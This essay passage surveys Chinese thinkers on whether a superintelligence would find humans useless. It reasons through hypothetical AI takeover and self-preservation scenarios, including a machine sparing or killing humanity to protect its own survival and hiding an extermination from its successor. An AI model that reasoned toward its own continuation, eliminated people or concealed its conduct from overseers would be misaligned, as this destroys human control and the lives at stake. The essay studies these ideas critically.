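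The project succeeds, but the god still cannot find a poem better than Li Bai's. It can search the cloud for a word, and it gives Yiyi and Big-tooth chips holding all the poems that contain their names. But its attempt to write software that recognizes good poetry has failed. In a sense the cloud has brought it no closer, because choosing a good poem from the cloud is as hard as composing one. If the poems are numbered in base 3,000, each number has twenty digits, one for each character in the poem, so specifying a poem's place in the cloud takes as much information as writing the poem out.

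Liu thus finds a use for humans even beside a vastly more powerful being. The god can produce anything, but it lacks Yiyi's ability to judge the result. Some people make a similar argument about present-day AI. On a panel with Liu at the China Science Fiction Convention in March 2026, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, said that hardly anyone may read novels generated at the press of a button, and that taste will be the last core human skill. The astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan said on the same panel that AI seems better than he is except on questions he knows well, where it seems stupider because he can judge its answers. He also asked where future experts would come from if AI did the basic work on which people train. If his worry is justified, people could lose their role as judges through lack of practice.

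How long the limit would hold depends on what makes a poem good. If a poem's quality does not depend on human readers, there is no obvious reason why a mind greater than ours could not recognise it. If a good poem is one that moves human readers, the god would have to consult them, but perhaps only for a while. AI developers already train models on large numbers of human judgements to predict which of two texts people will prefer. A god with a good enough model of Yiyi's taste would no longer need Yiyi, unless it also cared about how human taste would change. Most goals that people imagine for an unaligned superintelligence, such as making paperclips, do not involve human taste at all.

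Yiyi lives because the god happens to want something that only humans have. This wish is close to the curiosity that Elon Musk thinks would protect humanity, but it doesn't protect humans much. The god admires human poetry enough to dismantle the Sun for it, and the project doesn't require the god to put the humans back afterwards.

### One owner

"The Wages of Humanity" (2005), also translated as "For the Benefit of Mankind", comes closest to Harari's idea of a useless class. A fleet arrives carrying human paupers driven out of another planet. One of them explains that education there had once let clever children from poor families rise. Then a new technology could store knowledge directly in the brain, and the rich bought so much of it that nobody else could catch up. Wealth became more and more concentrated until one person, the Last Capitalist, owned the entire planet. His robots guarded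 its raw materials, and everyone else had to buy the air they breathed.

The Last Capitalist wants nothing from these people except that they leave his property alone. They live on what little they have until he no longer has room for them. Because he owns everything, anyone who is useless to him is useless in the economy. The paupers still know how to farm and build, but they have no soil to farm and nothing to build with, so they cannot even work for each other.

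The newcomers plan to take over Earth and keep all its people at the living standard of the poorest. Earth's rich respond by trying to give fortunes to the homeless and hiring an assassin to kill some of them. The homeless had been useless to the rich, but now their poverty could determine everyone's standard of living, so the rich have a reason to enrich or murder them. The homeless have the same skills as before and matter to the rich only because of how a stronger party plans to treat everyone.

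In the story, the poor become superfluous because nobody amended the law of property once labour had lost its value. The robots only enforce the Last Capitalist's rights under that law. At the March 2026 panel, Liu said that the principle that those who do not work shall not eat may no longer apply in an age of AI, because only a few people may have work. He thought that society would have to change how it distributes goods, and that failing to adapt would likely lead to unrest like that of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines. The public ownership that Liu Haijun proposes would prevent the disaster in the story, but not one in which a machine took the planet by force.

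### What a story can show

Fiction like this can make a possibility vivid and expose hidden assumptions. For example, people who think workers displaced by machines could always form their own economy may not have asked where those workers would get the land. Others assume that greater intelligence brings every other ability with it, and may not have considered a mind that can write every possible poem but can't pick out the good ones.

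Stories can't show how likely their outcomes are, because the writer chooses the facts. Liu decided that the reptiles would like the taste of people and that the god's software would fail, and he could have decided otherwise. Novelists also prefer gripping plots. A superintelligence that left for another star and never thought about humans again might be as likely as any of these outcomes, but it would give a novelist little to write about. Adding detail also makes a scenario easier to believe, even though each detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written.

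In People's Daily Online's *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (2026), Liu says that the darker themes of *The Three-Body Problem* were "narrative devices meant to engage readers", and that readers have since taken them for real laws of cosmic sociology. He says he might hesitate to include them if he could go back twenty years.

Putting an AI in the aliens' place also changes the premises. The Trisolarans evolved elsewhere and never needed anything from humans, but humans build AI and train it on human writing, and at first it will depend on their power stations and chip factories. This gives people some instrumental value to it at the start, and some time to act. In another respect an AI is worse, because it doesn't need breathable air. The Trisolarans need a planet with a tolerable climate and would presumably look after the one they took.

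### Liu on AI replacing humans

In his interviews Liu is much fonder of AI than readers of his stories might expect. The most recent was with the online channel 食贫道 in late 2026. As 纪源资本 paraphrases it, Liu says that humans could no more measure the intelligence of a superior alien than an ant on a table can measure a human's, and that the same would hold for an AI far beyond us. His comparison is about what the ant can know, whereas people usually compare humans to ants to show how little a superintelligence would care about them. If he is right, we should distrust confident predictions that a superintelligence will find humans useless, as well as confident predictions that it won't. The point has limits, though, because a beginner playing chess against a strong program can't foresee its moves but can safely predict that it will win.

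In October, Liu told People's Daily Online that he has "a strong affection for AI". Humans evolved to survive in the wilderness, he said, and with their present abilities will never spread beyond Earth, whereas AI might. He said the future that AI points to "may not belong to humans, but it will still be meaningful". Liu agrees with H. G. Wells that humanity must either fill the universe or perish. Here Liu himself, rather than a machine, judges people inadequate, and he does so by his own goal of spreading through the universe. Whether a future without people would be meaningful depends a good deal on the machines' goals, since machines that filled the galaxy with paperclip factories would also have spread beyond Earth.

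He doesn't apply the standard consistently. The longer Chinese version of the interview, Chen Yuanyuan's *《三体》发表20年，人民日报对话刘慈欣* (2026), includes his hope that people will travel into space themselves. He grants that someone might think robots and AI are enough for exploration, but says that human arrival has a meaning of its own, which values people for something other than doing the job best. In the same version he calls AI a philosophical "other". If AI passed the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses ours, and humans stayed as they are, he says it would become an alien in its own right and humans would face a question of survival. He thinks it more likely that humans would merge with AI, since those who cannot beat it can join it.

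In March he had been sceptical about merging. When the investor Mi Lei told the convention panel that humans and machines would evolve together, Liu replied that people might be consoling themselves. He took up the image of AI as an express train that would pass us in an instant and keep pulling away, and said that adding a little human intelligence to something so far ahead would hardly matter. He has not explained what changed his mind, if his mind has changed. The March argument is stronger on usefulness, because a merged being would have little reason to keep a human part that contributes almost nothing. People might still want to merge for their own benefit.

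Liu also told the panel that handing work and decisions to AI is irreversible. AI might give the power back if people asked, but by then they might not want it and would no longer be able to use it. Like Zhao, he worries about what would happen to people's minds and culture in a comfortable world run by technology, and he finds it hard to tell whether unrest or successful adaptation would be more dangerous. If he were rewriting his story "The Wandering Earth", in which people fit the planet with engines to escape a disaster in the solar system, he would consider uploading everyone to a small computer. Uploading would also cut humanity's upkeep to a tiny fraction, which would weaken one motive for getting rid of people, but it would give whoever ran the computer control over everyone in it.

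Liu's earlier statements were milder. In May 2023, just after ChatGPT had helped him compose a speech, he said in a live-streamed interview that its influence would not lead to AI ruling over humans, as Qu reported in the South China Morning Post. In March 2025 he thought it possible that AI would replace science fiction writers within ten or twenty years, according to Global Times' *AI possibly replacing writers in 10-20 years* (2025). That October, at a dialogue reported by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2025), he said that AI might carry human civilization across the cosmos, and he did not suggest that the future might belong to anyone else. By March 2026 he expected that AI might eventually take over most of humanity's work and decisions, as well as the running of society.

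## Zhang Xiaoyu: the price of human thought and a contract with successors

Like Liu, the Chinese writer Zhang Xiaoyu expects AI to take over most human work. He estimates that text from a machine is about 500 times cheaper than text from a person, and forecasts that AI will replace 99 per cent of jobs. Zhang had already written histories of technology, trade and industry when he published *AI文明史·前史* (2025), roughly "A History of AI Civilization: The Prehistory". The "prehistory" is human history, and Zhang writes that humans are prehistoric animals compared with AI.

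### Human equivalence

Zhang's measure, *human equivalence*, expresses an AI system's output as the number of people who could do the same amount of intellectual work, and compares what the two cost. The unit is the *token*, a small piece of text that a language model handles in one step, such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or one or two Chinese characters. Companies usually charge for their models by the token, so machine text has a market price.

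Zhang estimates that a person produces about 200 tokens a minute, roughly the pace of speech, and at most 200,000 a day. Sixteen hours at that pace would come to 192,000, so the daily maximum describes someone who talks from waking until bedtime. He puts the person's cost at 100 yuan a day, or about 14 US dollars. A model supplies a million tokens for about one yuan. The person's price for a million tokens is therefore

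100 yuan ÷ 0.2 million tokens = 500 yuan per million tokens,

which is 500 times the model's price. With the same 100 yuan, a customer could buy 100 million tokens, as much as 500 people could produce in a day without pausing.

The exact ratio means little because it changes a great deal with the assumptions. An eight-hour day halves the person's output and raises the ratio to about 1,000. A novelist who finishes 2,000 tokens a day on the same pay costs 50,000 times as much as the model. But one yuan per million tokens is the price of a cheap model, and Zhang's tireless talker would be only five times as expensive as a model priced at 100 yuan. Machine text is cheaper under all these assumptions.

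The larger problem is that a token count measures length rather than value. A surgeon who says "stop" at the right moment produces one token, which may be worth more than everything else said that day. People also do much of their thinking without putting it into words, so the count leaves out most of the work behind a short answer. For a model that reasons in text before it replies, the count includes every step, useful or not. Stanford professor Chris Potts uses the word "tokenflation" for the possibility that token use is growing faster than the measurable value it produces, as described in TWIML AI's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?* (2026). If a model used 500 tokens for every one that a person needed to reach the same result, Zhang's cost advantage would disappear.

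It would be better to compare the cost of a result that somebody can use. Suppose an attempt by a machine costs *k*, checking it costs *q*, and it succeeds with probability *s*. If the customer can keep trying and each attempt has the same chance, the average cost of a success is

(*k* + *q*) / *s*.

If an attempt costs one yuan, a person's time in checking it costs 50 yuan and 40 per cent of attempts succeed, each success costs 127.5 yuan on average. Making the tokens free would save only 2.5 yuan. Once tokens are cheap, reliability and the cost of checking matter far more than the price of tokens. Zhang's ratio would become more informative if machines could also do the checking, because *q* would then fall towards the price of tokens too.

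Even a perfect version of the measure would show only that humans were expensive suppliers, not that they were useless. Whether expensive suppliers can still earn a living is a question for economic models of wages. The 100 yuan is also a price from an economy that people own and run, so today's wages are a poor guide to what a superintelligence would have to spend to support a person.

### Ninety-nine per cent of jobs

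The Remote Labor Index offers a partial test of Zhang's forecast about jobs. For *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a person about eleven hours and cost about $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. At first the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

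In about thirteen months, the odds of success rose from 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10. If they kept multiplying at that rate, the score would pass 99 per cent in a little over a year and a half. A trend drawn through two points is unreliable, and the projects the agents still fail are probably the hardest. But Zhang's figure is no longer far-fetched for this kind of work.

Mazeika and colleagues limited the index to work that one person can do alone at a computer, leaving out projects that need physical labour, a team or conversation with the client. Most jobs involve some of these, and nursing and plumbing consist largely of them. Replacing 99 per cent of jobs would therefore take capable robots as well as better language models. Even if software can do two-fifths of a graphic designer's projects, she may keep her job and take on more clients.

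In 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare employment by age across occupations, grouped by how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Their August 2026 paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, put employment for that age group in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers. It did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

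In France, permanent hiring of young people has also fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere since late 2022, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), which finds no discernible fall in total headcount. Both results can hold if employers keep their experienced staff and stop recruiting beginners. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). A weak economy could explain the Canadian figures without AI, because it hurts people looking for their first job whether or not their occupation is exposed. It explains the French figures less well, because hiring there fell more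 in exposed occupations.

AI has probably left some young people without jobs, but none of these studies found anything close to the loss of 99 per cent. They are weak evidence about the long run, because the strongest agents are only weeks old and firms take years to reorganize around a new technology. American factories, for example, took decades to redesign production around the electric motor.

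Zhang's forecast could also come true without leaving people idle. In 1800 roughly three-quarters of American workers farmed, and today fewer than 2 in 100 do. Machines replaced nearly all of that work, and the farmers' descendants found other jobs. The game developer Feng Ji, who led the making of *Black Myth: Wukong*, argues that workers can no longer adapt this way. Feng (2026) writes in *后AI时代最重要的问题* that people could move up to mental work when machines replaced physical labor, but that AI replaces mental work itself and acquires skills faster than schools can teach them. This argument is stronger for office work than for work in general. Until robots improve, some displaced office workers could move into care or construction, although probably for less pay.

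### The one per cent and the rest

Zhang claims that AI will treat us as the top 1 per cent of humans treat the other 99 per cent. At present, though, the top 1 per cent need the rest as workers, customers and sometimes soldiers, and they live under laws that the rest have a vote on. The comparison becomes frightening only if that need disappears.

Two works from 2025 describe what might happen then, and neither scenario requires machines to turn against people. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine start from the *resource curse*, the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens. A government funded by oil doesn't depend on a skilled, taxpaying population, so it has less reason to build schools or listen to voters. Drago and Laine argue, as Harari does, that income from machine labour could have the same effect everywhere. They expect firms to automate from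 the bottom up, first by hiring fewer juniors and then by replacing increasingly senior staff. The first stage would produce a gap like the one the Stanford economists found among the youngest workers, although that gap could have other causes.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the economy, culture and the state together. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because the systems cannot run without them. A government needs people to pay taxes and staff its offices, and an army needs soldiers who will obey. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their choices as voters and consumers become easier to ignore. Losses of influence in one system also spread to the others. Companies with few human workers could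 use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and a state that taxed those companies would depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power.

The analogy with oil rests on disputed evidence. The political scientist Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that resource wealth did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and kept them.

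The Gulf states present a different problem for the argument, because Qatar and Kuwait hardly need their citizens' labour yet give them well-paid public jobs and generous benefits. Migrants do most of the work and have far fewer rights. If usefulness decided how states treated people, the migrants would be better off than the citizens. The citizens' claim on the state comes from kinship, law and the trouble they could cause. Pensioners in rich democracies also produce little for the market but receive a large share of public spending, partly because they vote.

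These examples suggest that people can do well without being useful if they have ties or power. An unaligned superintelligence would have no ties to anyone, so humans would have to rely on power, and machines could weaken that too. People can't pressure an employer by striking if it has no human workers, and rebellion is harder when the police are robots. Kulveit and colleagues make a more convincing case than the oil analogy alone, because they explain how people could lose their political protection after they lose their jobs. The loss is not inevitable, since voters who see it coming could secure a share of the income while they still have influence.

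Feng proposes securing it through a dividend. He fears that AI is turning intelligence from something workers sell into a form of capital, which would leave ordinary people with little bargaining power. But because the models learned from some five thousand years of civilization, he regards their abilities as a common inheritance. He wants the extra wealth shared equally among everyone, as a right that no one has to earn by proving their worth through performance. People would keep an income however little anyone needed them. Like the public ownership that Liu Haijun recommends, the scheme works only as long as whoever controls the machines obeys human law.

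In the same essay Feng suggests, in a hypothesis he admits is outrageous, that AI may have been gaining control of the world for the past four years, much as a highly evolved parasite exploits its host without killing it. People adopt AI because it saves time and because their competitors have it, and soon they can't stop. Once power grids, finance and livelihoods depend on computing, switching it off would be like cutting off their own air. This conflicts with Zhang's picture of a machine that has left people behind. If AI needs people as a parasite needs its host, it has a reason to keep them healthy, at least until machines can run the power stations and chip factories themselves.

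### The civilization contract

Zhang thinks a superintelligence might still have a reason to spare humans once it no longer needs anything they make or do. He calls this reason the *civilization contract*. It concerns two generations of machine, which we can call version 1.0 and version 2.0.

1. Version 1.0 can get rid of humans and has no other use for them.
2. It expects a version 2.0 that will surpass it as it surpassed humans.
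3. Version 2.0 will then have to decide what to do with version 1.0.
4. If version 1.0 exterminates the weaker intelligence that came before it, it sets a precedent for its own extermination. If it spares humans, it sets a precedent for sparing.
5. Version 1.0 wants to survive, so it spares humans.

Nobody signs this contract, and humans could not enforce it. They benefit from an understanding between machines, most of which don't exist yet. The idea resembles Liu's dark forest, except that the strangers are separated by time instead of space. Uncertainty about them is a reason for restraint here rather than a first strike, because version 1.0 cannot attack successors that don't exist yet.

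If the argument works, humans are not useless after all. They have instrumental value as evidence of how version 1.0 treats the weak, and they keep it however badly they compare with machines at everything else. In the inequality set out earlier, their contribution *b* becomes

*b* = Δ × *v*,

where *v* is the value that version 1.0 places on its own survival and Δ is the amount by which sparing humans raises its chance of surviving. If *v* is a million times the upkeep of humanity, a Δ of just over one in a million covers the cost. Zhang's argument is at its strongest here, because a very cautious machine might pay so small a premium even if it thought the contract would probably fail.

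But Δ could also be negative. A successor that disliked waste might think worse of a machine that had spent resources on creatures of no use to it. Version 1.0 would need a reason to think a merciful successor was more likely than a thrifty one, and the contract doesn't give one.

### Whether version 2.0 would care

By the time version 2.0 decides, version 1.0 has already spared or destroyed the humans, and version 2.0 cannot change that. Repaying version 1.0's mercy would require a sacrifice and bring nothing from version 1.0 in return. Version 2.0 has a selfish reason to honour the precedent only if it fears a version 3.0, which in turn must fear a version 4.0.

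Pensions have the same structure. In Paul Samuelson's 1958 model, each generation of workers can support the retired because it expects the next generation to support it in turn. The arrangement can last if everyone expects it to, but it collapses if everyone expects it to collapse, since nobody wants to pay in and receive nothing. Similarly, successive machines might settle into sparing or destroying their predecessors, and either habit would sustain itself. The contract therefore shows that selfish machines could spare their predecessors, but it doesn't establish that they would.

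The arrangement also requires every version to have a successor. If physics sets a limit to intelligence, some version will be the last, and it can destroy its predecessor without fear of a successor. The predecessor, foreseeing this, gains nothing by being merciful, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier version, back to version 1.0. The collapse is less certain if no version knows whether it is the last. Zhang's machines would also have only their expectations to sustain the arrangement, without the laws and voters that support human pension schemes.

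It is unclear whether humans, who come first in the sequence, would qualify for protection. Suppose each version follows the rule "spare those who spared the weak". Humans have driven the moas and many other species to extinction, and keep billions of animals in conditions that few people would call merciful. They may also have helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction, though archaeologists still argue about that. A strict version 1.0 could decide that humans had broken the contract before version 1.0 was built. To protect humans, the rule would have to ignore what they did to animals, perhaps because no animal built them. But then version 2.0 could find an equally convenient distinction between version 1.0 and humanity.

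### Hiding the evidence

Version 1.0 might try to get both benefits by killing the humans and hiding it. It would control the archives, and could say that humans had died in a nuclear war they started, which twentieth-century history would make plausible. But version 2.0 would by definition be more intelligent, and might notice inconsistencies that version 1.0 had missed. It might also find traces in the ground or read the truth in version 1.0's memory. A cautious machine could reasonably decide that the risk of exposure was greater than the burden of keeping humans alive.

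Slower methods would be much harder to detect. If version 1.0 let land and energy become too expensive for people, or made life without children more and more attractive, humanity could dwindle without anything that people would call extermination. The contract therefore protects people better from massacre than from the kind of neglect that Drago and Laine describe.

Zhang himself worries that a superintelligence could give people technology they are in no position to handle. Such a gift can be deadly even when the giver means no harm. In the early nineteenth century European traders sold muskets to the Māori of New Zealand, mostly in exchange for flax and food, and long-standing feuds turned into wars that killed perhaps 20,000 people. The traders had nothing to gain from the deaths. A superintelligence could do the same on a larger scale by giving every government a cheap new weapon or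 every household an all-absorbing entertainment. It might do so out of carelessness, or because the gift would remove humans and still leave it with a record of generosity. To help, the contract has to require looking after people, which takes more effort than leaving them alone and gives a successor many more terms to dispute.

### A successor that version 1.0 can control

Version 1.0 has easier ways to protect itself than setting an example. If it knows how to align a successor, it can build a version 2.0 that wants to preserve it, regardless of how version 1.0 treated humans. If it doesn't know how, it can decline to build one, since humans who went ahead without a solution would have shown it the danger.

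A superintelligence might not mind being replaced. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has reason to value its own survival only as a means to more paperclips. If version 2.0 will make them faster, version 1.0 loses nothing by being scrapped, and *v* in the formula above is close to zero. The contract matters only if version 1.0 values its own survival for its own sake or expects its successor to have different goals.

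That leaves a fairly narrow set of circumstances in which version 1.0 is strong enough to get rid of humans but too weak to prevent or align a dangerous successor. This could happen if several superintelligences were competing, since one that refused to build version 2.0 might find that a rival had built it. But rivals of roughly equal strength would already be watching how version 1.0 behaved, and they could refuse to deal with it or combine against it. That would give it a more ordinary reason to keep its promises and avoid looking murderous. It is uncertain whether the rivals would think badly of it for destroying humans, especially if they wanted a share of the land.

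The contract has a considerable advantage over most safety proposals because it requires nothing of the people who build AI. It is addressed to a machine that already has the wrong goals, so it might work even after every attempt at alignment had failed. But that also means nobody can test it beforehand, and that it is a poor reason to take risks.

### Chen Tianqiao and the machine that remembers

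Chen Tianqiao, the founder of the Chinese internet company Shanda, wants to change the machine's goals instead. *Humanity Must Entangle With Superintelligence to Survive, Argues Tianqiao Chen* (Zhang Xinyue, 2025) introduces his essay, which appeared in English on the business site TMTPost in December 2025. His view of usefulness is much the same as in the bleakest versions of the argument. He thinks a superintelligence bent on optimization would treat people who created no value as redundancy to correct. Some people hope to live as its pets, but Chen replies that owners keep pets to satisfy emotional needs, which such a machine would lack. He also thinks that competition makes it impossible to stop AI development, and that fighting AI would teach it to regard humans as an obstacle.

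He therefore proposes "entanglement", which means building human will and memory into the machine. Chen holds that a self consists of memory that shapes decisions and decisions that become new memories, so he wants to work on both. Developers would first make the record of human history the AI's autobiography. The system would remember the suffering at Auschwitz as its own, rather than learn of it as something that happened to other people, and would remember the perpetrators' crimes as errors it had once committed. Developers would then give it "functional pain", a very large penalty in its reward system for human suffering. The victim's suffering would act as an absolute veto, and the perpetrator's pleasure would count for nothing. Chen does not claim that the machine would feel any of this.

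If the penalties worked as intended, people would no longer have to be useful. The machine would avoid hurting them because of its own goals, whatever its successors might do. Chen's proposal is a form of alignment and faces the usual difficulties, including the possibility, raised by Zhao, that a machine able to rewrite itself might delete what humans had installed.

The autobiography is the less promising half. Language models have already learned from countless first-person diaries and memoirs. Training can make a model write "I" about Auschwitz, but a model can tell a story as its own without caring about the people in it. Even real memories of suffering make some people gentler and others vengeful.

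The penalty might do more, but Chen's version is dangerous. A system with an absolute veto on human suffering could satisfy it by painlessly killing everyone. It might also forbid surgery or childbirth. Developers would have to add a positive value for human lives and for people's own choices, then decide how much suffering those could outweigh. That decision is the hard part of the problem, and a veto avoids it only by giving suffering infinite weight.

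Chen may not regard human survival as essential. He writes that the aim is to extend human will rather than human life, and that it doesn't matter if a digital existence one day replaces our bodies. Zhang's contract would keep people alive as evidence without giving the machine any human values, whereas Chen's machine could carry human memories across the galaxy after the last human had died.

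## Chinese writers who deny that humans would be obsolete

Zhang Xiaoyu and Chen Tianqiao accept that machines will surpass people, but look for something that would keep people alive anyway. Other Chinese writers object to an earlier step in the argument. Some think human worth never depended on being the best at anything. Others expect people to improve along with their machines, or believe that machines lack something needed to replace anyone. Marxists blame the owners of the machines, and a few philosophers hope that humans and superintelligent machines can live together and both benefit.

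### Worth without superiority

Li Chenyang, a philosopher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, argued in 2021 that AI is putting an end to humanity as an ideal, according to which people have some quality that makes them special. He expects humanity as a biological species to carry on.

1. People have based their special standing on qualities that they thought nothing else had.
2. Engineers can give a machine any such quality.
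3. Humans therefore have no essence that sets them apart.
4. A change alienates people from themselves only if it takes away their essence, so they have no reason to mourn this one.

Li supports the first step with history. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that humans descended from animals, and Freud doubted that reason governs the mind. People then relied on their intelligence to set them apart, but machines are now matching it. For the second step, Li considers two ancient Confucian views of what distinguishes humans from animals. Mencius held that it is a heart that cannot bear to see suffering, and Xunzi held that it is the ability to form communities. Li replies that engineers can program a medical robot to stop when it detects suffering, and that combat robots can already coordinate.

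Li's medical robot is not a convincing example. Mencius describes someone who feels alarm at seeing a child about to fall into a well, and he insists that this alarm does not come from a wish to impress the neighbours. He cared about the feeling behind the act, whereas Li's robot only performs the act. Anyone who thinks human worth lies in feeling can accept everything Li writes about robots without changing their mind.

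The fourth step is also too quick. Li discusses a gardener in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi* who waters his plots from a jar. When a traveller tells him about a machine that could water a hundred plots a day, the gardener replies that ingenious machines produce ingenious minds, and that he would be ashamed to use one. Li thinks this refusal makes sense only if simplicity is essential to being human. But the gardener may just think that a simple life is better, as someone can prefer walking to driving without believing that walking is essential to being human. People can lose things that matter to them without losing their essence. Li himself gives an example, the long sea voyages with fellow passengers that overnight flights have replaced.

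He is more convincing on the loss of uniqueness. A woman who discovers she has an identical twin is worth no less than before. This is a good answer to Zhao Tingyang, who thinks humans would lose their metaphysical value under any machine ruler.

The claim that humans have an essence does not show that they would be useful to a superintelligence. An unaligned superintelligence would compare what humans contribute with the resources needed to sustain them, and neither depends on whether humans have an essence. Li mostly avoids this problem by asking engineers to make human benefit the primary goal of advanced AI. If they succeed, people will be safe whether or not they have an essence.

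Bing Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* explains why many Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than Western ones. Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans at the top of the universe, treat change as normal, and teach people to examine themselves first. Song adds that many of these philosophers do not believe machines will exceed human intelligence, so their calm depends partly on a forecast that may be wrong.

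### Humans who also improve

Han Shuifa objects to comparing future machines with present-day humans. Han imagines the first anatomically modern humans debating their future as we debate ours. When someone proposes cooking food, others object that it will enlarge people's brains, lengthen their lives, and make them less equal by producing a few exceptionally clever individuals. They object just as strongly to clothes, because clothes will change how people see the body. If the objectors had won, there would be no civilization to defend against AI. Cooking is probably older than our species, but that doesn't undermine the argument. People who are proud of civilization have already endorsed such changes, so Han thinks they cannot consistently treat present human nature as final.

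Han expects the next changes to come from gene editing, implants and direct links between brains and computers. Such a link might let people calculate without training or store memories on a chip. He also warns that someone who built a backdoor into an implant could control the person wearing it. One body might switch between several sets of memories, or several bodies might share one set, and courts would struggle to decide who had signed a contract or committed a crime.

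Gene editing is too slow to keep people level with machines. A child born this year from an edited embryo would not start work until the 2040s, whereas AI went from beating Lee Sedol at Go to producing new mathematics in about ten years. Implants could be much faster, but only because the computer would do the extra thinking, so the human part would be no more useful. Something similar has happened in chess, where for some years after programs overtook the best players, a person working with a program could still beat a program alone. Programs are now so strong that the human partner adds very little.

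Han also argues that AI cannot advance unless people do, because every improvement in AI has been a human achievement. If people stopped developing, he writes, AI would stay at its present level and threaten nobody. But a teacher can train a pupil to surpass her without getting better at the subject herself. Han's argument also weakens as AI systems take over the research that improves AI, which they have begun to do.

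Han thinks that if artificial agents with their own aims appear, they will compete with humans and so drive human evolution, as earlier tools did. But he warns that if human nature cannot change, humans will tend towards elimination and extinction. He therefore agrees with the pessimists that people as they are now would become obsolete. He is optimistic only about what people might become, though an unaligned superintelligence would have no reason to wait for them to catch up.

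### What machines are supposed to lack

Sherman Xie, a management scholar at Zhejiang University of Technology, bases his argument on a distinction that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. Instrumental rationality is about finding effective means to a given end, while value rationality is about judging which ends are worth pursuing.

1. AI has instrumental rationality but lacks value rationality.
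2. Anything that fully replaced humans would need both.
3. AI therefore cannot replace humans.
4. A tool that cannot judge ends will serve any end, so people who misuse AI could destroy humanity with it.

Xie submitted the article in October 2024, and some of its supporting claims are out of date. He wrote that AI could not achieve true innovation, but models have since settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. He also wrote that language models were confined to the virtual world and could not directly affect the real one, but AI agents now complete a sizeable share of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

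His main claim does not depend on these details, since a machine could prove theorems without caring about anything. But a firm that replaces an accountant with software wants correct accounts, whether or not the software has reflected on what is worth pursuing. Machines' lack of value rationality protects people from replacement only in roles where others want a judgement about ends, such as serving on a jury.

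In the superintelligence argument, Xie's first premise makes the danger worse, because a machine that was superb at finding means and never questioned its ends would behave just like the system that turns everything into paperclips. Xie blames the danger on misuse, but a harmless-looking goal would be enough to cause it. The two halves of his title are still compatible, because something can destroy people without replacing them, as a flood can.

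Xie ends with a letter from the psychologist Haim Ginott's book *Teacher and Child*, in which a concentration camp survivor describes gas chambers built by learned engineers and infants killed by trained nurses. He uses it to warn against technical skill without values. But the engineers and nurses did these things even though they were human and so had the capacity that Xie thinks machines lack.

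Yuan Wei, a Marxist scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings* (2021) that machines cannot engage in practice, the purposeful activity through which people change the world and themselves. He cites Marx's remark that even the worst architect differs from the best bee, because the architect has the building in mind before he starts. According to Yuan, an AI system only carries out instructions. It has no goals and invents nothing, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without knowing that it was playing Go. It also has no needs, not even an animal's need for food. Yuan concludes that AI is not human and so cannot surpass humans in every respect or rule them.

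This conclusion does not follow, because something can overpower people without being a person. Yuan's point about needs is better. If a machine had no purposes, people could be neither useful nor useless to it. But a machine with a task has something very like needs. A system that has to keep a warehouse running needs electricity, and if it is capable enough, it will plan how to secure it. Many AI agents now write out a plan before they act, which at least looks like what Marx's architect does.

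Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, philosophers at Xiamen University, reject the idea that only a biological brain can have mental states. *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* (Wang and Ma, 2023) defends functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does. They compare a mental state to a mousetrap, which is anything that turns free mice into caught mice, whatever its materials and mechanism. If pain and intention are like this, a computer could have them. Many philosophers reject functionalism, especially for feelings, so Wang and Ma have not shown that machines will ever feel anything. But to show that machines pose no danger of their own, Xie and Yuan would need to explain why no machine could even function like something with goals.

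### Who owns the machines

Yuan and Liu Haijun both trace the useless class to private property. Their argument has four steps.

1. Machines reduce the amount of labour that society needs.
2. Under capitalism, people without property have to sell their labour to live.
3. Machines that could have given these people free time therefore take away their living and make them appear useless.
4. Under public ownership, the same machines would give everyone free time and a share of the wealth.

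Liu Haijun writes that unemployment would not be a problem if people had a secure income, and that their uselessness is an illusion. Yuan hopes that people freed from work could live as Marx imagined, hunting in the morning, fishing in the afternoon and writing criticism after dinner.

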